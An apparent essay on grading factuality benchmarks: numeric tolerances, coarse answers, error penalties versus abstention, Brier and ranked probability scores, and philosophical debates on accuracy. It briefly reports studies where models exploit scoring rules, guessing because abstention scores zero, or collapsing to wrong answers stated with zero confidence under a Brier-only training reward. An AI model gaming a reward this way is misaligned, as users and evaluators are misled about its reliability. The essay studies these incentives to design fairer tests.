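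Tambi and colleagues dealt with this by listing plausible wrong answers to each question and setting the range to exclude them. For the Census question, they accept anything from 9.1054% to 9.1146%. Some ranges may need to be much narrower, as with a question about unemployment accounts in 1945. The gold answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 in "298" is faint, and 16 of 30 attempts gave a 6 instead. That $2,000 error is about 0.00003% of the total. They accept answers within one dollar, so the misread figure fails, but it would pass with a tolerance of 0.1%.

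Predicting every wrong answer is hard. The team listed 303 wrong answers across the 70 questions, but the agents gave only 20 of them. Of the 38 wrong numbers that at least four agents gave, 29 were missing from the lists. Narrow ranges can exclude mistakes that nobody predicted, so they are more dependable than the lists alone. The team also used a computer program to compare the numbers. A language model that graded the same replies using the same gold answers passed 32 wrong ones, most of them one digit off.

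*OfficeQA Pro* contains similar cases. On a question about a federal debt ratio, models took figures from another government office and used the wrong definition of debt, but their answers were about 0.5% off. A human participant typed 0.8525 instead of 0.88525, an error of 3.7%. A 5% tolerance would count all of these answers as correct.

A wide tolerance can still suit a test of whether a model can give a useful estimate, because how the model reached the number may not matter. When testing whether it can find and read a specific record, the tolerance should be smaller than the errors that misreading the record usually causes.

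### What should set the width

One reason to allow a range is that the gold answer may be uncertain. If reputable sources put a town's population at 9,800, 10,000 and 10,100, a model shouldn't lose a point for choosing one of them. The range could run from the lowest figure to the highest, and it needn't be symmetrical. This works only if the figures measure the same thing. If one includes the suburbs and the others don't, the question needs rewording instead of a wider range. In SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed 44 questions with numeric answers after checking whether the sources agreed with the original gold answer to within 5%.

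The right tolerance also depends on the question's wording. The Census question asks for two decimal places, so its range excludes "9.1%", even though that is a correct rounding and closer to the gold answer than 9.13%. A benchmark may still allow more error than its wording suggests. The question about unemployment accounts asks for an answer to the cent but accepts an error of up to a dollar, so an answer with a misread digit in the cents can pass. The most natural solution for the Edinburgh Castle question would be to remove either the word "exact" or the 5% range.

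A third consideration is what happens to someone who relies on the answer. Suppose a driver asks for the clearance under a bridge, which is 3.90 metres. A 1% tolerance accepts both 3.87 and 3.93. The first answer might cause a needless detour, but the second could lead the driver of a 3.92-metre lorry into the bridge. If the benchmark is meant to reflect this difference in harm, the accepted range should extend below the gold answer but not above it.

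These considerations can conflict. The bridge's measurement may be uncertain by five centimetres, while the driver needs it to within two. Accepting answers within five centimetres would be fair to the model, but it would make the score a poor guide to whether drivers can rely on the model's answers. A better test would use bridges with more accurate measurements, or ask for a safe lower limit.

Percentage errors also don't suit every kind of number. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) points out that a percentage error can't be calculated when the original value is zero, and that percentage changes are less meaningful when the value is itself a percentage. The Census answer has the second problem, since its error can be given as 0.02 percentage points or as 0.2% of 9.11.

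Dates and coordinates have arbitrary starting points, which makes percentages even less suitable. A 1% tolerance on the year 1961 would allow an error of almost 20 years. SimpleQA Verified asks for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, with a gold answer of 33.7738 degrees. A 1% tolerance would allow an error of about 36 kilometres, but none for a city on the Greenwich meridian. The benchmark accepts answers from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees, a strip less than five kilometres wide.

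Calculations can greatly enlarge an error, too. Another question in *TreasuryQA Bench* asks how much a set of appropriations changed from 1923 to 1924. The correct answer is $8,741,552.24 − $8,768,393.16 = −$26,840.92. In seven attempts, agents got a 1923 total that was $90,000 (about 1%) too low, so they reported an increase of $63,159.08 instead of a decrease. A designer who would accept a 1% error in reading the tables can't do so by allowing a 1% error in the final answer.

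If different users need different levels of accuracy, the benchmark can report results for many tolerances. *Acknowledging user requirements for accuracy in computational chemistry benchmarks* (2020) does this with a curve that gives the share of results with errors below each possible limit, and lets the user choose the limit. With a limit of 0.5 electronvolts, correcting for systematic errors raised one method's share of acceptable results to about 50% but hardly changed the other's. Correction could also help one language model more than another. If a model's figures are consistently 3% too low, a user can correct for it, but a single pass rate wouldn't reveal the pattern.

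### Coarse answers and GRANOLA

All the tolerances so far concern answers that may be slightly false. A model can also give a true answer with less detail than the gold answer. For example, Barack Obama was born on August 4, 1961. The answer "August 5, 1961" is close but false, while "1961" is less specific but completely true.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed a way of grading called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels", that treats these two answers differently. Each question has a list of gold answers, ordered from the most specific to the least. The grader looks for the most specific one that the response matches and records two scores:

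- Accuracy is 1 if the response matches any answer on the list, and 0 otherwise.
- Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the matching answer on the list. It is 0 if nothing matches.

The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly credit falls as answers become less specific. For a birth date with three gold answers, the scores are:

| Response | Position (i) | Accuracy | Informativeness, λ = 0.5 | Informativeness, λ = 1 |
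|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 4, 1961 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| August 1961 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1961 | 3 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| August 5, 1961 | No match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the grader recognises the wrong day. Yona and colleagues define a match by how many words the response and a gold answer share, which can miss this error. The response "August 5, 1961" shares two of its three words with the gold answer "August 1961", and those are the gold answer's only words. The overlap score is the harmonic mean of 2/3 and 1, or 0.8. If the threshold for a match is below 0.8, the false date counts as a true but less specific answer. A grader that can interpret dates would avoid this mistake.

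The informativeness score also depends on how many levels the list contains. For a question about where someone died, the list might be "Paris" and "France", which gives "France" a score of 0.61 with λ = 0.5. Adding the region "Île-de-France" between them moves "France" to third place and lowers its score to 0.37, although it gives as much information as before. The formula also reduces credit by the same proportion at every step, although going from a day to a month multiplies the possible dates by about 30 and going from a month to a year multiplies them by only 12.

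Yona and colleagues built their lists automatically for 12,452 questions. They gave a language model short descriptions of the people and places involved and asked it for less specific versions of each answer. A manual check of 124 questions found no false gold answers, but some were trivial. For example, when the question is which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton, the list includes "a music label", which is true but obvious from the question. Without a rule against such answers, a model could get a perfect accuracy score by repeating what the user already knows.

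The method made the biggest difference when models chose a level of detail that suited what they knew. When the team asked ChatGPT in 2023 for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, it gave three different wrong dates on separate attempts, all in the correct year, 1958. The team tested a procedure that collects several responses from a model and has a language model state what they have in common, which here is "1958". On average, accuracy was nearly 20 points higher with this procedure when the grader accepted less specific answers. With ordinary responses, the more lenient grading made little difference, because the models nearly always gave specific answers, even when those answers were wrong.

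Some later benchmarks have a label for coarse answers, such as AA-Omniscience's "partially correct". SimpleQA's questions instead state the required detail, as in "What day, month, and year was the municipality of Tipacoque, Boyacá, Colombia, created?" For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues corrected gold answers whose dates were too specific or not specific enough for the question. Stating the required detail makes grading easier, but a model that can give only the year then gets no credit for it.

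With numbers, it can be hard to tell a coarse answer from a near miss. If the gold answer is 24.8, "25" is true when it means "25 to the nearest whole number" and false when it means "exactly 25.0". A tolerance ignores this difference. The table applies the 2024 and 2025 SimpleQA rules to five possible answers about Edinburgh Castle, where the correct number is 2,111,578:

| Answer | True or false, if we read round numbers as rounded | 2024 rule | 2025 range |
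|---|---|---|---|
| 2,111,578 | True | Correct | Correct |
| 2,111,532 | False | Incorrect | Correct |
| 2.1 million | True | Incorrect | Correct |
| 2.2 million | False | Incorrect | Correct |
| 2 million | True | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Neither rule separates the true answers from the false ones. The 2025 range accepts "2.2 million", which is not a correct rounding, and rejects "2 million", which is. To treat coarse answers fairly, a grader could check whether the correct number falls within the range implied by the answer's precision, and then record separately whether the answer is precise enough for the question. Under this method, "2 million" would count as true, though it may be too coarse. The answer "2,111,532" would count as false but be recorded as very close.

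## Scoring claims that are only probable

A model that isn't sure whether Barack Obama was born on August 4 or August 5, 1961, can give only the year, give a full date and say how sure it is, or decline to answer. A full date is either right or wrong, so the grader has to decide whether the model's uncertainty should affect the score. In a similar debate, philosophers have long argued about when a high probability is enough to justify believing or asserting something.

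### The lottery and the preface

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described what people now call the lottery paradox. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Before the draw, "ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, and so does the same claim about every other ticket. Now make two assumptions that both look harmless:

- It is rational to believe a claim if its probability is at least 0.99.
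- Someone who rationally believes several claims can rationally believe all of them joined by "and". (Philosophers call this closure under conjunction.)

Under the first assumption, a person may believe each of the 1,000 claims. Under the second, they may then believe that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help, because a lottery with 100,000 tickets leads to the same problem.

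The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, has no lottery in it. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and each has a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The author should therefore expect at least one mistake, even though each claim is very probably true. Much the same applies to a model-written biography containing 100 claims.

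### What to give up

Some philosophers reject the threshold and say that nobody should believe ticket 17 will lose, only that it very probably will. But the author's claims are only very probable too, and we rely on claims like them all the time, so these philosophers need another way to distinguish the two cases. One candidate is the kind of evidence. If a newspaper reports that ticket 17 lost, readers believe it, although newspapers may well misprint more than one result in a thousand. A false report would need an explanation, such as a misprint, but a win for ticket 17 would not, because some ticket had to win.

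Kyburg kept the threshold and rejected closure under conjunction. On his view, a person can believe each of the 1,000 claims without believing that they are all true together. This restricts ordinary reasoning, which constantly combines premises, but only slightly when the premises are few and highly probable. As with Edgington's verities, the conclusion of a valid argument can be no more improbable than its premises' improbabilities added together. Two premises with a probability of 0.999 each guarantee a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.998, while 1,000 such premises guarantee no minimum above 0.

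Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. Before a lottery draw, nobody knows that your ticket will lose, so by this rule nobody should tell you "Your ticket will lose", even if it does lose. Ordinary conversation gives this some support, because you could fairly object "You don't know that!", and the speaker would probably retreat to "Well, it almost certainly will."

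John Hawthorne, who also links assertion to knowledge, showed that the problem is hard to confine to lotteries. Someone with little money might say "I won't be able to afford a safari this year", and most people would accept that the speaker knows this. But it implies that the speaker won't win a big lottery prize. If they know the first claim, it seems they could deduce the second and so know it too. Other philosophers prefer a weaker rule, which requires a speaker to have good reasons but not knowledge. A doctor who gives a well-supported diagnosis that turns out to be wrong has said something false, but it seems harsh to say that the doctor shouldn't have said it.

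### Truth, warrant or stated confidence

Suppose a model writes "Ticket 17 will lose" before the draw, and the ticket loses. A grader who scores truth gives full credit. A grader who scores warrant, meaning whether the model had good enough grounds for the claim, might give none. A third option is to have the model state its confidence, as in "Ticket 17 has a 99.9% chance of losing", and score that number against the result.

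Most factuality benchmarks score only whether an answer is true, so a lucky guess scores as well as a well-supported answer. Warrant is harder to score because the grader usually sees only the answer, not the grounds for it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses a setting where the grounds are visible. It tests three commercial products that are supposed to answer questions from a collection of documents, using SimpleQA Verified's 1,000 questions. For 18 of the questions, the collection didn't contain the answer. The products should have declined these, so the paper counts any answer as a violation, even a correct one.

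The test asked each product the 18 questions three times. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials and was right in 33 of them. A grader scoring for truth would credit those 33 answers, whereas this test penalised all 53. Which approach is fairer depends on the user. A correct answer from the model's memory is fine for someone who just wants to know the fact, but not for a law firm that wants every answer to come from its own files.

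### Deriving the penalty for errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes benchmarks that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining is never the best choice on such a benchmark, because "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0. A model therefore gets a higher expected score by guessing a stranger's birthday than by abstaining, even though the guess will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

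The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let p be the model's credence in its answer and L the penalty for a wrong one. Abstaining still scores 0. The expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 when p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, the expected score for answering simplifies to (p − t) / (1 − t). The table gives this score for an answer with a credence of 0.8 and for a claim that one of the 1,000 tickets will lose.

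| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at p = 0.8 | Expected score at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.998 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | 0.99 |
| 0.9995 | 1,999 | −399 | −1 |

Anyone who takes the rule from the 2025 text should check it, because that text gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2. It also says at one point that a model should answer "I don't know" when its probability of being correct is *above* the threshold, which is the wrong way round. The version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the correct penalty of 3. It also describes an equivalent rule that people may find easier to follow: 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75, it is worth guessing only with more than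 a 75% chance of being right. (The index that Jackson and colleagues compute for AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 0.5.)

The penalty gives much the same result for the lottery as Kyburg's approach. At t = 0.9, a model that makes all 1,000 claims separately gets 999 right and one wrong, and scores 999 − 9 = 990 points. If it instead claims only "Every ticket will lose", it scores −9. Similarly, the preface author's 100 claims have a combined expected score of 90 when graded separately, but about −5.3 when graded as one claim. A model can therefore score well by asserting each claim separately and abstaining on the combined claim.

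No threshold below 1 can reproduce Williamson's rule. A threshold of 0.9995 makes it unwise to say that a ticket will lose in this lottery, but not in one with a million tickets, even though nobody knows that result in advance either. The penalty deters claims only for being improbable, so it treats a claim about a lottery ticket the same as an equally probable one that someone read in the newspaper.

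### Telling models the threshold

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the rule in the question, with wording such as "Answer only if you are > t confident". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its scoring guide may still give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without the scoring rule in the question. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, every model's score under that penalty improved. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, the models abstained more often but not often enough, and all four had negative average scores, which were worse than they would have got by always answering "I don't know".

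They also tested a simple precaution against errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the question stated no scoring rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, which gives a company that wants a high accuracy figure a reason not to use it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. When the question told the models always to answer, the second attempt helped them choose a better answer, and accuracy rose slightly.

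Stating the rule can also help separate knowledge from willingness to guess. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong. When the question included an instruction to give a best guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, with 21.8% right compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

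Do Rosario and colleagues deliberately left the rule out, because they wanted to know how the products behave as sold. They applied a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8:

| Product | Accuracy | Abstentions | Score with penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

OpenAI's product overtook Google's and stayed first at every penalty from 1 to 9. The scores include the penalties for correct answers that the documents didn't support. Without those penalties, Google's score would be about 0.85, still second. The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last here, though its score was not significantly different from Google's.

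### Training models to follow a threshold

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to adjust to any threshold given in its prompt. The training used Kalai and colleagues' wording, with a new random threshold for each example. The trained model's abstention and error rates hardly changed with the threshold.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in the training method. The method collects a group of responses to each question and gives each one a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong answers:

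| Threshold | Rewards (correct, wrong) | After subtracting the average | After also dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 0.9 | 1, −9 | 5, −5 | 1, −1 |

The division cancels the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9, so the model can't learn from it. Only groups that contain all three of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of that difference, and these groups were rare.

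He and colleagues removed the division, but very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds. Multiplying every reward at a given threshold by the same positive number doesn't change when it is worth answering.

The result was a single model that responds to the threshold. On average across eight benchmarks, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a small model's abstentions from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, accuracy generally met the target.

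Obscure facts were much harder. On SimpleQA Verified, a larger model trained the same way got only 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. Across targets from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as a model trained only to be correct. It did abstain more, which reduced its losses, but it was poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A penalty can train a model to use information about its own reliability, but even a well-designed penalty won't help much if the model has very little of that information.

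*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes giving credit for abstentions instead. A correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0, and an abstention earns credit that depends partly on how often an earlier version of the model got that question right. A model does better by answering only when its chance of being correct exceeds that credit, so the confidence it needs varies from question to question. This may be useful in training, but it would be a strange way to compare models, since each would face a standard based partly on its own past performance.

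### Objections to penalties

Someone has to choose the threshold, and no single value suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They argue that a stated threshold is at least fair to the models, even if it is arbitrary, but concede that users rarely state one. A model could do well on a test that states its threshold and still misjudge how careful a user needs it to be when the user's question doesn't include one.

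High penalties also magnify mistakes in the benchmark. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. Suppose a perfect model answers every question correctly, but the grader marks it wrong on that 3%. Its average scores would be:

- with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9): 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70
- with a penalty of 99 (t = 0.99): 0.97 − 99 × 0.03 = −2.00

In the second case, a perfect model would score higher by refusing to answer anything. Requiring 99% confidence makes sense only if the benchmark's own verdicts are considerably more reliable than that.

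Another complaint is that penalties favour models that rarely answer. An assistant that never answers scores 0, ahead of the four models that had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, though nobody would want to use it. The complaint is weaker if the penalty reflects real harm. If one wrong answer harms a user as much as nine correct answers help, the user is better off with no assistant than with one that is right 80% of the time. But if the benchmark's designers picked 9 only because it was a familiar number, a negative score is weak evidence about a model's usefulness. Publishing the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions lets readers apply their own penalty.

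Kalai and colleagues also call the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", since they don't measure how large an error is. A birth date that is one day late gets the same penalty as one in the wrong century.

### The Brier score

A grader can avoid choosing a threshold by asking the model for a probability. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that also works here. Let c be the stated probability that a claim is true, and let the outcome be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

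Brier score = (c − outcome)²

Lower is better. A model that says 0.8 gets 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's real credence gives the best expected score. To see why, suppose a model's real credence is p and it states c. Its expected score is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. The first term is smallest when c = p, so exaggerating or understating confidence can't improve the model's expected score.

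Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. The table compares the Brier score with the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, for a model whose real credence is 0.7.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain distance, a model that is 70% sure should claim to be certain.

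The Brier score is lenient with extreme claims. In the lottery, a model that gives every ticket a 0.999 chance of losing scores 0.000999 on average. One that gives every ticket a chance of 1 scores 0.001, which is only slightly worse. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is much harsher. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so a single false claim of certainty makes the score infinitely bad.

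Neither rule measures how often the model's answers are correct. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0, has a perfect Brier score. Calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the share of correct answers, has the same weakness. This matters when such a score is used as a training reward. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems and tested it on an easy set. The model got 95.4% right when the reward was for correctness alone, but 0.03% when the reward was based only on the Brier score.

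The simplest fix is to give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. In the same test, this brought accuracy back to 95.3%. But if the Brier score counts double, a model with a chance p of being right has an expected score of at most p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better to write "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which scores 0. On a set of reading questions, rewarding correctness alone gave an accuracy of 62.7% on the easy ones and 21.0% on the hard ones, while also subtracting double the Brier score reduced these to 53.0% and 9.6%.

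This combined score is closely related to the error penalty. Start with the threshold rule and multiply all its scores by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. Suppose a model states a confidence of c, and we treat it as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is c − c²/2 if the answer is correct and −c²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives:

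- correct: 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong: −c²

These equal 1 minus the Brier score and 0 minus the Brier score. Tan and colleagues proved more generally that giving every threshold some positive weight always produces a proper rule. The Brier score fixes these weights in advance, so using it still involves a choice about thresholds. Someone who acts only on answers that are at least 99% certain might want very different weights.

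### Grading "probably" and "I think"

Models usually express doubt in words, and graders need a rule for those too. In SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues instruct the grader to check whether a hedged response eventually commits to one answer. If it does, the grader marks that answer and ignores the hedge. If it doesn't, the response counts as not attempted. Their examples include these responses to the question about the names of Obama's children:

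| Response | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Gives Malia and Sasha, but adds that it isn't sure | Correct |
| Suggests that the names may be Betsy and Olivia, and asks if that is right | Incorrect |
| Lists three possible pairs, one of them right, without choosing | Not attempted |
| Admits not knowing the names, but says there are three children | Incorrect |

The rule stops a model from earning credit by listing guesses until one is right. It also ensures that errors still count when a model adds "I think" to everything. But it gives "probably Malia and Sasha" and "definitely Malia and Sasha" the same mark. A model that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong therefore does not score any higher, although its users would benefit from the hedging.

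The rule also affects how to read the "hedged" column in the benchmark's results, which gives the share of questions not attempted. The share is 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64.5% for Claude Opus 4, both models from 2025. The column includes plain refusals and leaves out hedged responses that commit to an answer, so it doesn't show how often either model expressed doubt.

A grader who wants hedges to count could translate them into probabilities and apply the Brier score. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally assigned them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and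 37% for people. People also disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

These differences affect the score. If a model calls a claim "possible" and the claim is false, the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.26 on the models' reading of the word and 0.14 on the human reading. If the claim is true, the scores are 0.24 and 0.40. Asking for a percentage removes the need to translate the word into a number, but the grader is then judging a kind of answer that users seldom see.

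## Scoring probability and closeness together

A model can be both unsure of an answer and nearly right. Suppose two models are asked how many planets the solar system has. Model A gives a credence of 0.5 to 8 and 0.5 to 9, while Model B gives 0.5 to 8 and 0.5 to 20. The correct answer is 8, so both models gave it the same credence, but A's other guess is off by one and B's is off by twelve.

The models get the same Brier score. For a question with many possible answers, the grader adds up the squared errors over all the answers, so each model gets (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.5.

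### The ranked probability score

Weather forecasters have a rule that does separate them. The ranked probability score looks at claims of the form "there are at most m planets" instead of "there are exactly m planets". Let F(m) be the credence that the number is at most m, and let the outcome be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't:

ranked probability score = sum over all m of (F(m) − outcome)²

| Claim | Outcome | A's credence | B's credence | A's error | B's error |
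|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At most 9, 10, … 19 (11 claims) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 11 × 0.25 = 2.75 |
| At most 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.25 | 3.0 |

Lower scores are better, so A wins easily. The rule is also proper because it is a sum of Brier scores. Reporting the probabilities one actually believes gives the best expected score on each claim, and so the best expected total.

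That matters because giving credit for closeness could reward a model for misreporting. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, imagines someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is one, and rules out every other number. If there are eight, putting the 0.1 on seven would be closer to the truth than putting it on one. Should this person move the 0.1 from one to seven? The table gives the expected scores, calculated from the person's own credences, for the ranked probability score and for a version that adds up absolute rather than squared errors.

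| Report | Plain errors | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on one | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Shifted: 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on seven | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Scoring with squared errors instead of plain ones makes honesty the better choice. With plain errors, a person gets a better score by claiming a 10% chance of seven planets, which they know is false.

### Oddie's incompatibility proof

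Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that the usual measures of accuracy for credences can't properly measure both probability and closeness to the truth, although so far it has looked as though one rule can. Many philosophers hope to derive the rules of rational belief from the single aim of having accurate credences, and their derivations need a proper measure. If no proper measure respects closeness to the truth, these derivations rely on a measure of the wrong thing.

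James Joyce, who started this programme, suggested that closeness needs no separate score, because beliefs closer to the truth bring more true beliefs with them. Kepler thought the Earth's orbit was an ellipse and Copernicus thought it was a circle. Both were slightly wrong, but Kepler's belief brought many more true beliefs with it, such as that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies with the seasons.

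Oddie tests this on a weather question with two features, hot or cold and rainy or dry, where the truth is hot and rainy. Counting true beliefs fails here, as it did for Popper's definition, because someone certain that it is hot and dry has no more true beliefs than someone certain that it is cold and dry. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proposed giving some claims more weight than others. If only "hot", "rainy" and their negations count, "hot and dry" scores better than "cold and dry".

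Weights don't solve every problem, though. Oddie's main requirement, Weak Proximity, is that if someone has spread their credence over several possibilities, moving all of it to whichever of those is closest to the truth never makes them less accurate.

Now compare two forecasters when the weather is hot and rainy. One is certain that it is hot and dry. The other gives 0.5 to "hot and dry" and 0.5 to "cold and rainy". Both possibilities contain one error, so by Weak Proximity the certain forecaster must be at least as accurate. The Brier scores on the two features are:

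- certain forecaster: 0 for temperature + 1 for rain = 1
- hedging forecaster: 0.25 for temperature + 0.25 for rain = 0.5

A hedger who splits their credence evenly between two equally near misses scores better than someone who is certain of one of them, and Oddie shows that this isn't specific to the Brier score. Suppose a rule gives each claim a penalty between 0 and 1, increases the penalty as the credence gets further from the truth, and treats true and false claims symmetrically. If the rule is proper, the penalty for a credence of one half must be less than 0.5. Two of these half-errors therefore always receive a smaller total penalty than one complete error.

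A designer could try to avoid this by choosing different weights. If the weights are fixed in advance and treat claims with the same pattern of distances alike, the hedger above wins unless all the weight goes to whether heat and rain occur together. But then a hedge between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry" wins.

If the weights are allowed to depend on the truth, with closer claims counting for more, Oddie's proof needs an extra condition called Substitution, which requires that replacing a possibility with a closer one always improves accuracy. Weak Proximity and Substitution together make up Strict Proximity, and no proper rule of this kind satisfies both.

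Removing the upper limit on the penalty doesn't help either. Under the logarithmic score, being certain of something false usually brings an infinite penalty, so "hot and dry" ties with "cold and dry". The only possibility Oddie leaves open is a rule that doesn't add up errors claim by claim. Nobody had proposed one, and Oddie thought the prospects poor.

### Does the ranked probability score escape?

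The ranked probability score is proper but fails Weak Proximity. Suppose again that there are eight planets. A model that is certain of nine scores 1, while a model that gives probability 0.5 to seven and 0.5 to nine scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, where lower is better. Nine is as close to the truth as seven, so Weak Proximity requires the certain model to do at least as well as the other.

That is a defect only if Weak Proximity was a reasonable demand. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, says it wasn't. Dunn describes a forecaster who starts with equal credence in three false forecasts and then becomes certain of one that is closest to the truth. On Dunn's view, this forecaster has moved closer to the truth in one sense but has also overcommitted to one falsehood, and the overcommitment can reduce accuracy more than the closeness increases it. Schoenfield agrees that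 accuracy can depend on how evenly someone spreads credence over the false options, as well as on how close those options are to the truth.

The planet example supports the reply, because a user who hears "seven or nine, equally likely" knows to allow for both, unlike one who hears "certainly nine". Still, the reply isn't obviously right. The forecaster's total credence in falsehoods is 1 before and after, and in a 2015 blog post Schoenfield and Brian Knab had themselves defended the principle that the distribution of that credence shouldn't matter.

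Schoenfield's positive proposal is to apply the Brier score to all the "at most" claims with equal weight, which is the ranked probability score under another name, apart from a constant factor. It rewards closeness in a limited way. If two forecasts differ only because they swap credences between two numbers on the same side of the truth, the one that gives the closer number more credence always scores better. Across the truth, this can fail. With eight planets:

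- 0.9 on six and 0.1 on seven scores 1.81
- 0.9 on six and 0.1 on ten scores 1.64

Ten is further from eight than seven is, yet the second forecast scores better. Schoenfield gives a similar example and calls this kind of result ugly. The result seems more reasonable when the forecasts are used to make decisions. Unlike the first forecast, the second allows a 10% chance that there are more than seven planets, which is true. Someone designing a poster with room for seven would be better off with the second. Schoenfield defends the rule along these lines, arguing that its features are the ones that matter in practice to people who don't yet know what they will have to decide.

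The choice of claims to score still depends on the question, as it did for Miller's weather words. In another of Dunn's examples, the evening will be both rainy and windy. A forecaster gives this a probability of 0.1, and gives 0.3 each to rain only, wind only and neither. She then rules out "neither" and scales up the rest. Her credence in rain rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and so does her credence in wind. But her credence that there will be either both rain and wind or neither falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Whether she has become more accurate depends on which of these someone wanted to know. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven also concludes that once hypotheses can be more or less close to the truth, the right way to score probabilities depends heavily on context.

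### Setting the weights afterwards

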